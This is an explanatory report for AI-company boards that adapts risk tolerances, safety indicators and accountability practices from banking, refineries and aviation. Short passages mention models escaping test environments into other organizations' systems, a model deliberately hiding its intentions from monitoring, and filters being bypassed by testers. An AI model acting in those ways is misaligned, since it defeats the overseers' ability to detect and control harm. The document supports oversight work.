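Suppose the harm is an attack that kills at least a hundred people. The company expects 50 serious attempts a year to use its model for such an attack. Based on the model's test scores, experts estimate that each attempt would have a 0.2% chance of success if the company had no safeguards. All these numbers are invented.

Without safeguards, the expected number of attacks is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 a year, or about one a decade. The board has set a tolerance of 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. Safeguards therefore have to cut the expected number to a hundredth of its original value, which means stopping 99% of the attempts. As a formula:

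required share stopped = 1 − tolerance ÷ (attempts × chance of success)

The KRI threshold is the test score that corresponds to the 0.2% estimate, and the KCI threshold is safeguards that stop 99% of attempts. A less capable model with a 0.02% chance of success per attempt would need safeguards that stop only 90%. If the company's best safeguards stop 95%, it can stay within the tolerance only with a model whose chance of success is 0.04% or less, assuming the number of attempts stays the same.

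An attempt here means a whole campaign by one person or group, which may include hundreds of requests to the model. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests is much weaker than one that stops 99% of dangerous people. Someone who makes 100 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of at least one success. If a manager reports that "the filter stops 99%," a director should ask whether that means 99% of requests or 99% of people.

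The company also has to show that the safeguards are as good as it believes. If the safeguards stop all of about 300 realistic attempts staged by testers, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. The same confidence in a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, again with no failures. These results only hold if the testers are as skilled and persistent as the real attackers.

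### When an input is wrong by a factor of ten

The estimates of attempts and success could easily be ten times too high or too low. With the tolerance fixed at 0.001 a year, the required safeguards change as follows:

| Attempts a year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.001 | None |
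| 50 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 50 | 2% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 2% | 10 | 99.99% |

A tenfold error in one input adds or removes a nine from the share of attempts the safeguards must stop, for example changing it from 99% to 99.9%. If the company builds safeguards that stop 99% of attempts and the real chance of success turns out to be 2%, it should expect 0.01 attacks a year, ten times what the board accepted. It should expect the same number if the original estimates were right but the safeguards stop only 90%.

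At 0.01 attacks a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. A period without attacks is therefore almost no evidence that the company is within its tolerance, so the board has to monitor the inputs to the risk estimate. The number of attempts deserves particular attention because it can rise even if the model doesn't change.

### What developers have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked how much of this AI companies had put in writing. It scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, each graded from 0% to 100%. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

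Companies scored a median of 17% on the part of the assessment that covers tolerances and indicators, and a company that copied its peers' best practices would still score only 39%. Companies did worst on stating a tolerance, where Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

No company combined severity with probability in stating the risk it accepts. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, also without a probability. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". These statements are like a bank saying that it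 wants to avoid losing $2.4 billion without saying how likely such a loss may be.

Companies did somewhat better on indicators that didn't need numbers. Several described capability levels that would trigger stronger safeguards, but eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative KRI thresholds. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, with no explanation of what counts as meaningful. One of the few exceptions was OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI, which was a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

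No company scored above 10% on quantitative KCI thresholds for safeguards on deployed models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one such threshold might be that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed. Without a number like this, the company hasn't decided what its safeguards must achieve, so nobody can do the calculation in the worked example.

The scores deserve some skepticism. The assessors worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from a framework that SaferAI researchers had proposed, so the scores partly measure how closely companies followed SaferAI's advice. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its document, which came third of the twelve. The assessors gave credit for written commitments regardless of whether a company kept them or had chosen sensible thresholds. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since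 rewritten.

A company might also have a more precise statement that only its directors see. That would help the board somewhat, but little in the public documents suggests that such statements exist. A director can find out by asking management what yearly probability of each harm it considers unacceptable.

### Invented precision

Many people will find the worked example absurd, because nobody knows that there will be 50 attempts, and the table shows that plausible errors can move the required safeguards from none to 99.99%. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that linking capabilities to risk in numbers is still challenging with current methods. A board that saw only "99%" in a report might reasonably take it for a measurement, although it is derived from two guesses and a preference.

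This is a good objection to reporting a single number, but a weaker one to doing the calculation. If the calculation shows that the company could need anything from no safeguards to nearly perfect ones, the directors learn that management doesn't know how strong its safeguards need to be, which a rating of "low" would have hidden. Management should report the range and the reasons for it, and plan for the worst end until it has better evidence. It can also say which estimate it could improve most easily. Attempts leave traces in usage logs, while the chance that an attack would succeed may stay uncertain for years.

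The method also suits misuse better than the risk that a model will act harmfully by itself. A company can try to count people's attempts at misuse, but it is much less obvious what to count when the harm starts with the model. Google DeepMind declined to attach any acceptance criteria to its thresholds for that risk because it considered the thresholds exploratory. A board may have to make do with a description of the unacceptable event and a rough probability, and treat both with more suspicion.

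### Harm to outsiders and the missing capital

When a bank loses money, its shareholders lose first, and they chose that risk in return for a profit. The victims of an attack that an AI model made possible did not agree to the risk. It is strange for an AI company's directors to decide how many such attacks a year are acceptable, especially since the company's shareholders profit when the directors accept more.

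Other dangerous industries mostly avoid this because regulators set the tolerance. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Campos and colleagues think regulators should likewise set the tolerance for AI, through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want companies to consult the public, write the tolerance down, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

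It would be better for companies to publish the level of risk they accept, though their lawyers may dislike this. A document in which directors accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of mass deaths would look terrible in court after an attack. But every company that releases a capable model already accepts some such chance through the safeguards it picks, and outsiders can't object to the number unless they can see it.

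AI companies also lack a measure that works as capital does for banks. Capital gives banks a common unit for risk and an upper bound, because a bank that loses more than its capital fails. The same reasoning would mislead an AI company, which can't lose more than everything it owns even though the harm to other people could be many times larger. The worst outcomes would therefore cost the company no more than lesser disasters that also bankrupted it.

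Besides money, the FSB's definition of capacity includes a bank's technical infrastructure, expertise and ability to manage risk. This part is more useful to an AI board, which could define capacity as the amount of danger that its company has shown it can control. In the worked example, if tests show that the safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the company has the capacity for a model that would cause 0.02 attacks a year without them. A more dangerous model would require better safeguards, however much money the company had. Unlike capital, though, this capacity can't compensate victims if the safeguards fail.

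### Measuring risk against competitors

Several developers compare themselves with others instead of setting an absolute limit on risk. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and that Google DeepMind had added a provision allowing it to consider how little risk it added beyond what its competitors already posed. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses letting them judge their safeguards partly by what rivals were doing. Anthropic now at least requires its board to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such comparisons.

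The comparison has some logic, because keeping a model off the market may prevent very few attacks if a competitor's model already gives attackers the same help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if less careful ones go ahead anyway.

The baseline keeps moving. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" problem, in which risk across the industry rises without anyone noticing because each company compares itself with a recent state of affairs. If each of five successive models raises risk by 20% over the one before, risk ends up at about 2.5 times its original level, though each increase looks small. Developers also use different baselines, including their own previous model, a competitor's model, human performance, and an earlier state of the world.

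The FSB advises that banks' risk limits may refer to industry benchmarks but should not be based strictly on comparison with peers. Banks learned in 2008 that everyone in a market can be taking too much risk at the same time.

An AI company's board can follow the same rule by requiring management to report both a model's total risk and the risk it adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Only the total should count against the tolerance. A small added risk may be a good reason to release a model that exceeds the tolerance, but the directors should then record the release as an exception to their limit. Even limits on total risk add up across companies, since ten companies that each stay within 0.001 attacks a year would together allow about one a century.

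## Choosing indicators that warn before an accident

A risk limit is useful only if something the company measures changes before the harm occurs. In the years before its refinery in Texas City, Texas, exploded in March 2005, the oil company BP had many safety figures. The ones its top executives watched most closely were improving, but they did not measure the risk of an explosion. The investigations that followed led to the methods refineries and chemical plants now use to choose indicators, and AI developers can use many of them.

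### The explosion

On the morning of March 23, workers were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. Operators left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while flammable liquid filled a distillation tower, according to *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007) from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The liquid was normally six and a half feet deep, but by 1 p.m. it had reached 158 feet. The control room's instrument showed less than nine feet and falling, because its settings came from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975.

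Twenty minutes later, about 7,600 gallons of liquid shot out of the open stack of an overflow drum in under two minutes. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapor. All 15 people who died were in or near temporary work trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet from the drum.

BP had many warnings before the accident. Almost every startup of the unit since 2000 had produced abnormally high liquid levels and pressures, and BP had investigated none of those startups. Flammable vapor had escaped from the same drum on eight known occasions, and the refinery had investigated three. A legally required study of the tower's pressure relief system was 13 years overdue. Each of these could have been an indicator if someone had tracked it and reported it up the management chain.

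People inside the company knew about the danger. In 2002, a new refinery manager found the equipment "in complete decline." The site's safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

### The figures that reached BP's directors

At the CSB's urging, BP paid for an outside review led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, interviewed more than 700 people and examined all five of the company's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control so that they don't leak, burn or explode.

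The Panel's central finding was that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as evidence that its processes were safe. The report quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who explains that this doesn't work because explosions are so rare that they barely affect a company's injury figures in a normal year. Those figures measure how well the company handles minor hazards. Companies that tie bonuses to them have even more reason to rely on them alone.

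After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP acknowledged to the British safety regulator that injury figures could "provide a false sense of security." Its board still received them, in management's annual reports to the committee of outside directors that oversaw safety. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 17% in 2000 and by 20% in 2002, and the overall frequency of injuries fell again in 2003 and 2004. In the report for 2005, management wrote that performance excluding Texas City was "consistent with BP's historical improvement trend."

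The number of leaks at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Management told the committee in mid-2003 that it would start monitoring leaks and overdue inspections, but according to the Panel, none of the later reports to the committee discussed how the company was doing on either.

The figures also lost detail as two successive reporting levels combined each refinery's results with others, so nobody at the top could see one bad refinery among several good ones. The US Department of Energy warned its own facilities about this problem and described the refinery data as "aggregated and lost as it moved up the reporting chain" (DOE 2007).

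BP's directors were better informed than those of Blue Bell or Boeing. They had a committee, and its papers listed the physical condition of the company's plants as a serious risk for several years in a row. The papers also described the new standards that management was introducing in response, but the directors had no figure showing whether those standards were working.

### What the investigators recommended

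In Recommendation 7, the Baker Panel told BP to adopt a set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety and report them to its executives and its board. Each indicator was to have a minimum target, and BP was to review each indicator's usefulness at least every two years. BP had six months to begin. The Panel warned that a long search for a perfect set would probably do more harm than good.

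As a stopgap, the Panel proposed an index of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries. In its example, a plant with 400 workers has ten fires, nine releases, three injuries and one death in a year. The death counts as ten, so the total is 32. Dividing this total by the 800,000 hours worked and multiplying by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 people work in a year, gives an index of 8.0.

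This index counts a short circuit in a 120-volt switch the same as a fire from a leaking pipe. That makes sense for plant managers, who should look into both. But a plant could halve its index just by fixing its switches, so directors have reason to ask for its components as well as the total.

In Recommendation 9, the Panel asked the board's directors to monitor process safety themselves and to hire an independent monitor who would report to them every year for at least five years. It also asked them to publish results every year, at least as prominently as the company's injury and environmental figures. The Panel wanted the board to consider whether it had enough expertise to challenge what management told it.

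The CSB went further, calling on BP to appoint an additional director who knew process safety. It also asked the board to make sure that senior executives used leading and lagging indicators. It asked the oil industry's trade association and the main refinery workers' union to write a common standard for those indicators.

### BP's later reports and the Deepwater Horizon

BP did much of this. Its board chose L. Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had sat on the Panel, as its independent monitor. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), the company told the agency that it was tracking the following in a quarterly report:

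- an index of process safety incidents;
- fires and explosions;
- leaks, releases of flammable gas, and the number and volume of oil spills;
- overdue inspections and tests;
- progress on its new management system and on its assessments of major accident risks.

A board committee, an executive committee and the refineries' managers all reviewed these numbers. The CSB was satisfied and closed its recommendation in January 2013.

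By then BP had suffered a worse disaster. On April 20, 2010, a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the rig Deepwater Horizon and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the spill, one purpose of their visit was to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day of work because of an injury.

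Nobody had designed the refinery indicators for drilling, so it would be unfair to conclude that they had failed. The mandates of the Panel and the monitor covered five American refineries. Hopkins argued in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that counting leaks suits a refinery but is of little use for a well, where the event to watch is a kick, an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the hole. Six weeks before the blowout, the crew had taken about half an hour to notice a kick at this well. Reports of the number of kicks and the time taken to detect them would have warned a board about the risk of a blowout.

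An AI company could make the same mistake. After a scare over weapons advice, it might build good indicators for misuse by customers and have none for AI agents that act on their own inside the company. Directors can guard against this by first listing the worst outcomes and then checking that each has at least one indicator.

### Why nobody can manage disasters by counting them

The figure of 300 clean tests for a failure rate below 1% comes from the approximation that, after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. After 30 clean trials, it could therefore be about 10%. At that rate, the chance of 30 clean trials in a row is about 4% (0.9³⁰).

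Suppose neglect doubles a refinery's risk of an explosion, from one every 20 years to one every ten. The chance of getting through the next five years without an explosion falls only from 78% to 61%. Directors who see five years without one therefore can't tell whether the refinery is being neglected.

Changes show up sooner in counts of more frequent events. Texas City had 94 more leaks in 2003 than in 2002. If leaks are independent of each other, two such years usually differ by about 30 through chance alone, so an increase of 94 is hard to attribute to chance. Better reporting could still explain some of the increase, and a board should ask whether it does, but it can ask after one year instead of twenty.

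BP's management did send its directors one count of serious events. Major incidents related to the condition of its plants fell from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003, and management credited its new risk plans for the drop. The Baker Panel thought this showed a lack of understanding, since process accidents are too infrequent for year-to-year trends to mean much. That criticism seems slightly harsh, because chance alone would not normally produce a drop that large. The worse problem is that the count covered the whole company, so directors could learn nothing from it about Texas City, where leaks increased in the same year.

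### HSG254: two kinds of indicator for every safeguard

In 2006, the year after Texas City, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator that had investigated Grangemouth, published a method for choosing indicators. *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254) starts from the idea that a major accident usually requires several safeguards to fail at once. The company therefore needs to find the weaknesses in each safeguard while the others still work.

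For each important hazard, a team lists what could go wrong and which safeguards prevent it. It defines success for each safeguard and sets two kinds of indicator. The lagging indicator counts the times the safeguard failed in use. The leading indicator comes from routine checks that the most important parts of the safeguard are working as intended. HSE calls the combination "dual assurance."

The guide's worked example is a site with 160 chemical storage tanks. One safeguard is inspection and maintenance, which succeeds if there are no unexpected leaks from hoses, pumps, valves, pipes or tanks. The lagging indicator is the number of such leaks. The team chooses two leading indicators: the share of critical equipment that performs to specification when tested, and the share of repairs finished on time.

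The team drops the number of fires started by faulty electrical equipment, since such fires should be too rare for the count to be of much use. It also drops the share of inspections completed on schedule, although that is a common indicator, because the condition of the equipment is closer to what matters, and a plant can complete every inspection on time even if half its equipment is broken. BP had picked overdue inspections as one of its two new measures in 2003.

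The same method could apply to a filter meant to keep a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Success means that no user gets useful help. The lagging indicator is the number of harmful answers that reviewers later find in real conversations. The leading indicators could be the share of staged attacks that the filter stops and the share of all conversations that it checks. Measuring the second would have exposed the 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

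HSE wants senior managers to choose the point at which an indicator demands their attention, not the person whose work it measures. It recommends putting the results on a single sheet, and it explains what to suspect when the two kinds of indicator disagree:

| Leading indicators | Lagging indicator | HSE's likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | Good | The company is measuring something too far removed from the control that matters |
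| Good | Poor | The safeguard doesn't work, even though staff operate it as planned |

The advice in the first row is risky for a company that faces rare disasters. If the checks look bad and nothing has gone wrong, the company may have been lucky, and a manager who wants to get rid of an awkward indicator could cite HSE for support. The advice is sound only when the lagging events are common enough that a good result is evidence of safety. For rarer events, a board should assume that the bad reading is right until someone shows otherwise.

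For companies with many sites, HSE suggests marking an indicator red for the whole organization if it is red at any one site. This would have kept Texas City's results from being hidden in an average. The rule works less well as the number of sites grows. If each of 50 sites has a 5% chance of being red in any month, the combined indicator will be red 92% of the time, and directors will stop looking at it. It is better to give them a list of the red sites.

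### API 754: four tiers of events

The standard that the CSB had asked for appeared in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry group, it built on CCPS definitions. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, publishes the standard as Recommended Practice 754 and released a fourth edition in August 2026. API (2026) sorts events and indicators into a pyramid of four tiers, with the rarest and most serious events at the top.

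- Tier 1 contains the most serious releases of material, judged by harm to people, effects on the community, damage to equipment, or the amount released.
- Tier 2 contains releases with smaller consequences.
- Tier 3 contains challenges to safety systems that stopped short of a Tier 1 or 2 event. Testifying for API, Keim listed examples such as operating outside safe limits, demands on safety systems, bad inspection results and small leaks.
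- Tier 4 measures operating discipline and the management system, for example through overdue inspections and incomplete training.

To compare sites of different sizes, companies turn the top two tiers into a rate, which Keim gave as:

event rate = (number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events × 200,000) ÷ total hours worked

If a refinery's 1,500 workers each work 2,000 hours a year, together they work 3 million hours. Six events in that year give a rate of 6 × 200,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.4 per 100 workers.

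API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use, because the indicators in Tiers 3 and 4 differ between facilities. The public can therefore compare companies only on their rarest events, which are the least useful for predicting future accidents. Directors are not limited to public data and should see all four tiers.

The second edition raised the damage at which a fire counts as Tier 1 from $25,000 to $100,000, according to Chemical Processing, so a $60,000 fire was no longer a Tier 1 event. The fourth edition adjusted the cost thresholds again for inflation. A company that updates its definitions should recalculate its figures for earlier years, or its directors may mistake the change in definitions for an improvement in safety.

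The Baker Panel's data also include two counts of overdue pipe inspections at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Between the end of 2003 and the end of 2004, the number of individual measuring points overdue fell from 68,164 to 60,030, while the number of piping systems overdue nearly doubled, from 442 to 881. A manager could have truthfully reported either an improvement or a sharp deterioration. BP had to correct its figures for these pipes several times because of counting errors in the maintenance database.

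The CSB did not close its request for a standard until October 2022, and then only as an "acceptable alternative." Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that the drafting committee lacked the regulators, environmental groups, community leaders and outside scientists the agency had hoped for. If AI developers write a common standard for their indicators, they will face the same complaint, so they would do well to invite such people at the start.

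### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

There is less evidence for these methods than their popularity suggests. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a professional body, encourages companies to track leading indicators but cautions that they are "not predictive of the future." Explosions are so rare that it is hard to test whether an indicator predicts them.

Studies therefore look at more common outcomes. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared a survey of safety culture at American nuclear power plants with the plants' safety records. Plants with better survey scores tended to perform better at about the same time, but the link to later performance was less certain. *Leading or lagging?* (Lingard and colleagues, 2017) followed a large Australian construction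 project for five years. Supposedly leading indicators, such as the frequency of safety talks, both preceded changes in the injury rate and followed them, as one would expect if managers hold more talks after somebody gets hurt.

Texas City shows that a single leading indicator can mislead a board. The Baker Panel's table lists 8,050 overdue inspections there at the end of 2000 and 1,788 at the end of 2004, though the totals aren't fully comparable because data for some types of equipment are missing in some years. A director who had received only this number would have seen a large improvement in the years before the explosion, whereas the rising number of leaks would have indicated deterioration. At the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, BP's data showed almost no overdue inspections in any year, yet the Panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and numerous overdue pipes.

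A company can at least test its indicators against the tier above. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, a training workshop, teaches companies to check Tier 3 and 4 indicators for their "leading value." If overdue repairs warn of danger, small leaks or alarms should tend to increase in the months after many repairs are overdue. An indicator that fails this test for a couple of years should probably be replaced. Passing the test doesn't prove that an indicator would warn of a catastrophe, since catastrophes may have different causes from small leaks.

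Hopkins thinks much of the argument over leading and lagging indicators is a waste of time. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), he compared the Baker Panel's report with HSE's guide and found no clear or consistent distinction between the two types. The Panel calls a leak a lagging indicator because a safeguard has already failed, but a leak also warns of a possible explosion. Under HSE's definitions, a worn valve counts toward a leading indicator if an inspector finds it and a lagging one if it leaks first. Hopkins would rather ask whether an indicator measures how well the company controls its major hazards, and whether the events it counts happen often enough to yield a meaningful rate.

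Classifying indicators as leading or lagging accomplishes little by itself. The labels are useful only for making directors ask how much harm must occur before an indicator changes. An injury rate rises only after someone is hurt, while a count of leaks rises when material escapes, even if no one is hurt.

### Four tiers for an AI developer

A company that builds frontier models can adapt API's pyramid. The examples below are suggestions, since no industry standard of this kind exists for AI.

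| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI developer | Where the analogy is weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Serious harm | A large release, a death or a major fire | Deaths or major damage caused by a model or with its help; theft of a frontier model's weights | The harm often happens elsewhere, and nobody may trace it to the model |
| 2. Lesser harm or loss of control | A smaller release with limited consequences | An agent enters an outsider's computer system without permission; a user obtains prohibited weapons advice | A leak can be weighed in pounds, but there is no agreed measure of how bad an answer was |
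| 3. Safeguards challenged or found defective | A relief valve opens; an inspector finds a pipe too thin | A monitor stops an agent during a forbidden action; testers get past a filter; some conversations run without required filters | Attackers adapt and corrosion doesn't, so the count can change while the safeguards stay the same |
| 4. Overdue safety work | Late inspections, repairs and training | Security fixes past their deadline; alerts that no person has reviewed in time; safety tests unfinished before a planned release | Refineries know from long experience which late work matters, while AI developers mostly have to guess |

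The 2026 incidents in which models left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems would belong in Tier 2, or in Tier 1 if the damage was serious. A company tracking Tier 3 might have noticed earlier attempts that its controls happened to stop.

Hours worked are a poor denominator for AI companies. A refinery's danger grows roughly with its size and workforce, but a few thousand employees can run a model for hundreds of millions of people. Events per million conversations would be a better measure for public products, and events per thousand hours of operation for agents. Even then, the rate can fall while harm grows. If Tier 2 events rise from 20 to 30 while conversations rise from 100 million to 200 million, the rate drops from 0.20 to 0.15 per million. The board should therefore see the count next to the rate.

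Tier 3 numbers are hard to interpret even when they are accurate. Blocked requests for weapons advice could jump because more people are trying, because the filter has improved, or because it has started blocking innocent chemistry students. Repeating the same set of staged attacks every month gives a more consistent measure, provided the company also adds new attacks as criminals invent them. It should report the old and new sets separately so that the board doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in how well the safeguards work.

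The pyramid's most serious weakness is its assumption that minor and major failures share causes. This is reasonable for refineries, where poor maintenance can lead to both small leaks and large explosions, and decades of records are available to check it. Nobody knows whether the minor failures of AI models have the same causes as a catastrophic one would. A model that deliberately hid its intentions might produce very few Tier 3 events, and the board would see an excellent record. AI failures may also be less independent than leaks, since a flaw in a model is present in every copy and could cause thousands of events on the same day. A long period of low numbers would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the statistics for leaks would suggest.

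Tier 4 is the easiest place to begin, because a company can count its overdue safety work without a theory of how AI disasters happen. The Baker Panel's advice to start within six months with a reasonable set of indicators also applies to AI companies, but its two-year interval for reviewing them is too long. A refinery has much the same equipment after two years, while an AI developer may have replaced its models several times, so it should review its indicators with every major new model.

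## Naming a responsible executive and setting alert levels

An indicator is of little use if nobody has to respond when it changes. Aviation regulators require airlines to name one executive who is accountable for safety, and many airlines also set alert levels in advance, which are the readings that require a response. AI developers could adopt the accountable executive almost unchanged, but alert levels suit only some of their indicators.

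### Safety management systems in aviation

A safety management system (SMS) is a company's organized way of finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires one in Annex 19 to its founding treaty. The annex covers airlines, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports, among others. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) makes a revised version applicable from November 26, 2026.

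The American version, 14 CFR Part 5, originally covered only airlines. In April 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended it to charter and air tour operators and to most companies that both design and build aircraft. The current text, in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, gives most existing companies in these groups until May 28, 2027 to comply.

Both sets of rules have the same four components: a safety policy, risk management, checks that the controls work, and training and communication. Part 5 also requires a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of those reports every six months.

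### Who the accountable executive must be

Under Part 5, each company has to identify an accountable executive who, whatever other jobs that person holds:

- is the final authority over the operations that the FAA has licensed;
- controls the money those operations need;
- controls the staff they need; and
- keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety.

These conditions rule out most people with "safety" in their job title, because they can rarely ground a fleet or double a maintenance budget. The executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews safety performance and orders corrections. Other managers run the system day to day and report to the executive.

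ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) adds that this person is typically the chief executive and should have the authority to stop an operation. It distinguishes responsibilities, which a manager can delegate, from accountability, which nobody can. The executive can't delegate ensuring that safety policies are appropriate and that staff know them, providing enough money and people, or setting the limits of acceptable risk.

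The manual is slightly inconsistent, because it forbids the executive to delegate decisions about safety risks but allows lower managers to accept risks up to a certain level. The sensible reading is that the executive sets the limits, and managers decide within them and pass larger risks upward.

A safety manager advises the accountable executive and reports directly to them. ICAO warns against giving the safety manager's job to the finance manager, who would compete for the same money, or to someone who would have to assess operations they help run.

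Part 5 does not mention a board of directors. ICAO's top safety committee, sometimes called a safety review board, consists of the accountable executive and senior managers, with the safety manager as an adviser. Boeing had an internal committee with the same name, and its lack of any channel to the directors counted against the directors in court. An airline could comply fully with Part 5 while its directors heard nothing about safety, so an AI developer that copies the system has to add a duty to report to the board.

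### Indicators, targets and alert levels

In ICAO's main example, an organization starts with 100 runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) per million takeoffs and landings in 2018. It then takes four steps:

1. It sets an objective, which is to halve the rate by 2022.
2. It defines an indicator, the yearly number of excursions per million takeoffs and landings. The definition should include the purpose, the calculation, the source of the data, the reporting schedule, and who collects, checks, reports and acts on the figure.
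3. It sets targets of fewer than 78 in 2019, 64 in 2020 and 55 in 2021.
4. It sets an alert level, which ICAO calls a trigger. This is a value, fixed in advance, that starts an evaluation or a decision.

The organization meets its 2019 target but misses the next one and exceeds the alert level in two reporting periods in a row. An organization can miss a target while still improving, but more slowly than planned. An alert is a stronger signal because it means the figure has moved outside the range that managers expected. ICAO stresses that an alert doesn't prove failure. It gets the attention of people who can decide whether to act.

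Some indicators are better without a target. If a company tries to keep safety reports below a certain number, employees may stop reporting, and if it sets a minimum, they may report trivia. The same would be true of the staff reports of possible policy breaches that Anthropic's board receives each quarter. Directors should watch the trend in those reports without rewarding anyone for a particular number.

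### Calculating an alert level

The usual method uses the mean and standard deviation (SD) of past figures. The SD measures how far those figures typically are from the mean. Suppose an airline makes 4,000 landings a month and counts unstabilized approaches, in which a plane comes in too fast, too high or off course. Last year's monthly rates per 1,000 landings were 4, 5, 3, 4, 6, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 2 and 4.

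These add up to 48, so the mean is 48 ÷ 12 = 4. To find the SD, the airline subtracts the mean from each month's rate and squares the result. The squares add up to 12, their average is 1, and the square root of that is an SD of 1. The alert levels for this year follow:

| Line | Value | An alert follows if the rate is above it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean + 3 SD | 7 | One month |
| Mean + 2 SD | 6 | Two months in a row |
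| Mean + 1 SD | 5 | Three months in a row |

If the rates from January to April are 4.6, 5.4, 5.2 and 5.7, the airline gets an alert in April, the third month in a row above 5. None of these months is worse than the worst month of last year, so a manager who looked at them one at a time would probably see nothing wrong.

If the rates vary randomly around 4 in a bell curve, the rule will give a false alarm about once in 16 years. If the true rate rises to 6, the chance of an alert within three months is about 75%. An airline with 20 such indicators should still expect about one false alarm a year, which is a reason not to treat each alert as a crisis.

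Many airlines and regulators use the rule about consecutive months, but it is not in the current manual's guidance on alert levels. The fourth edition, from 2018, describes the mean plus the SD as "one method" and shows lines at one and two SDs. A training note, ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, adds the third line but no rule about consecutive months. A fifth edition of the manual was due in late 2025, but IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reported that it had slipped into 2026. ICAO's *Guidance Material* page still offers the fourth.

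Annex 19 doesn't require companies to set alert levels for every indicator, though some national regulators still recommend them. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025) lists alert criteria beside the target for each of its example indicators. An AI company that adopts the one, two and three-month rule should describe it to its board as a reasonable convention.

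### Where the calculation fails

The airline in the example has about 16 unstabilized approaches a month, enough for a stable average, but the method gives absurd results for rare events. Suppose a company had two serious incidents last year, in different months. The mean is 0.17 a month and the SD is 0.37, so the one-month line is about 1.3. A month with one serious incident this year would therefore not trigger an alert.

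It also gives companies with bad records higher alert levels. If the airline's rate had the same mean of 4 but an SD of 3, the one-month line would be 13 instead of 7. ICAO acknowledges that volatile figures usually produce a higher alert level. The lines also rise after a bad year because the company calculates them from that year's data. A board can prevent that increase by keeping the original baseline until it approves a new one.

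Short histories are also a problem, because the first alert line can fall within the range of past results. ICAO's training note uses four yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which have a mean of 3 and an SD of 0.5. The first alert line is therefore 3.5, which the rate had already reached in two of the four years.

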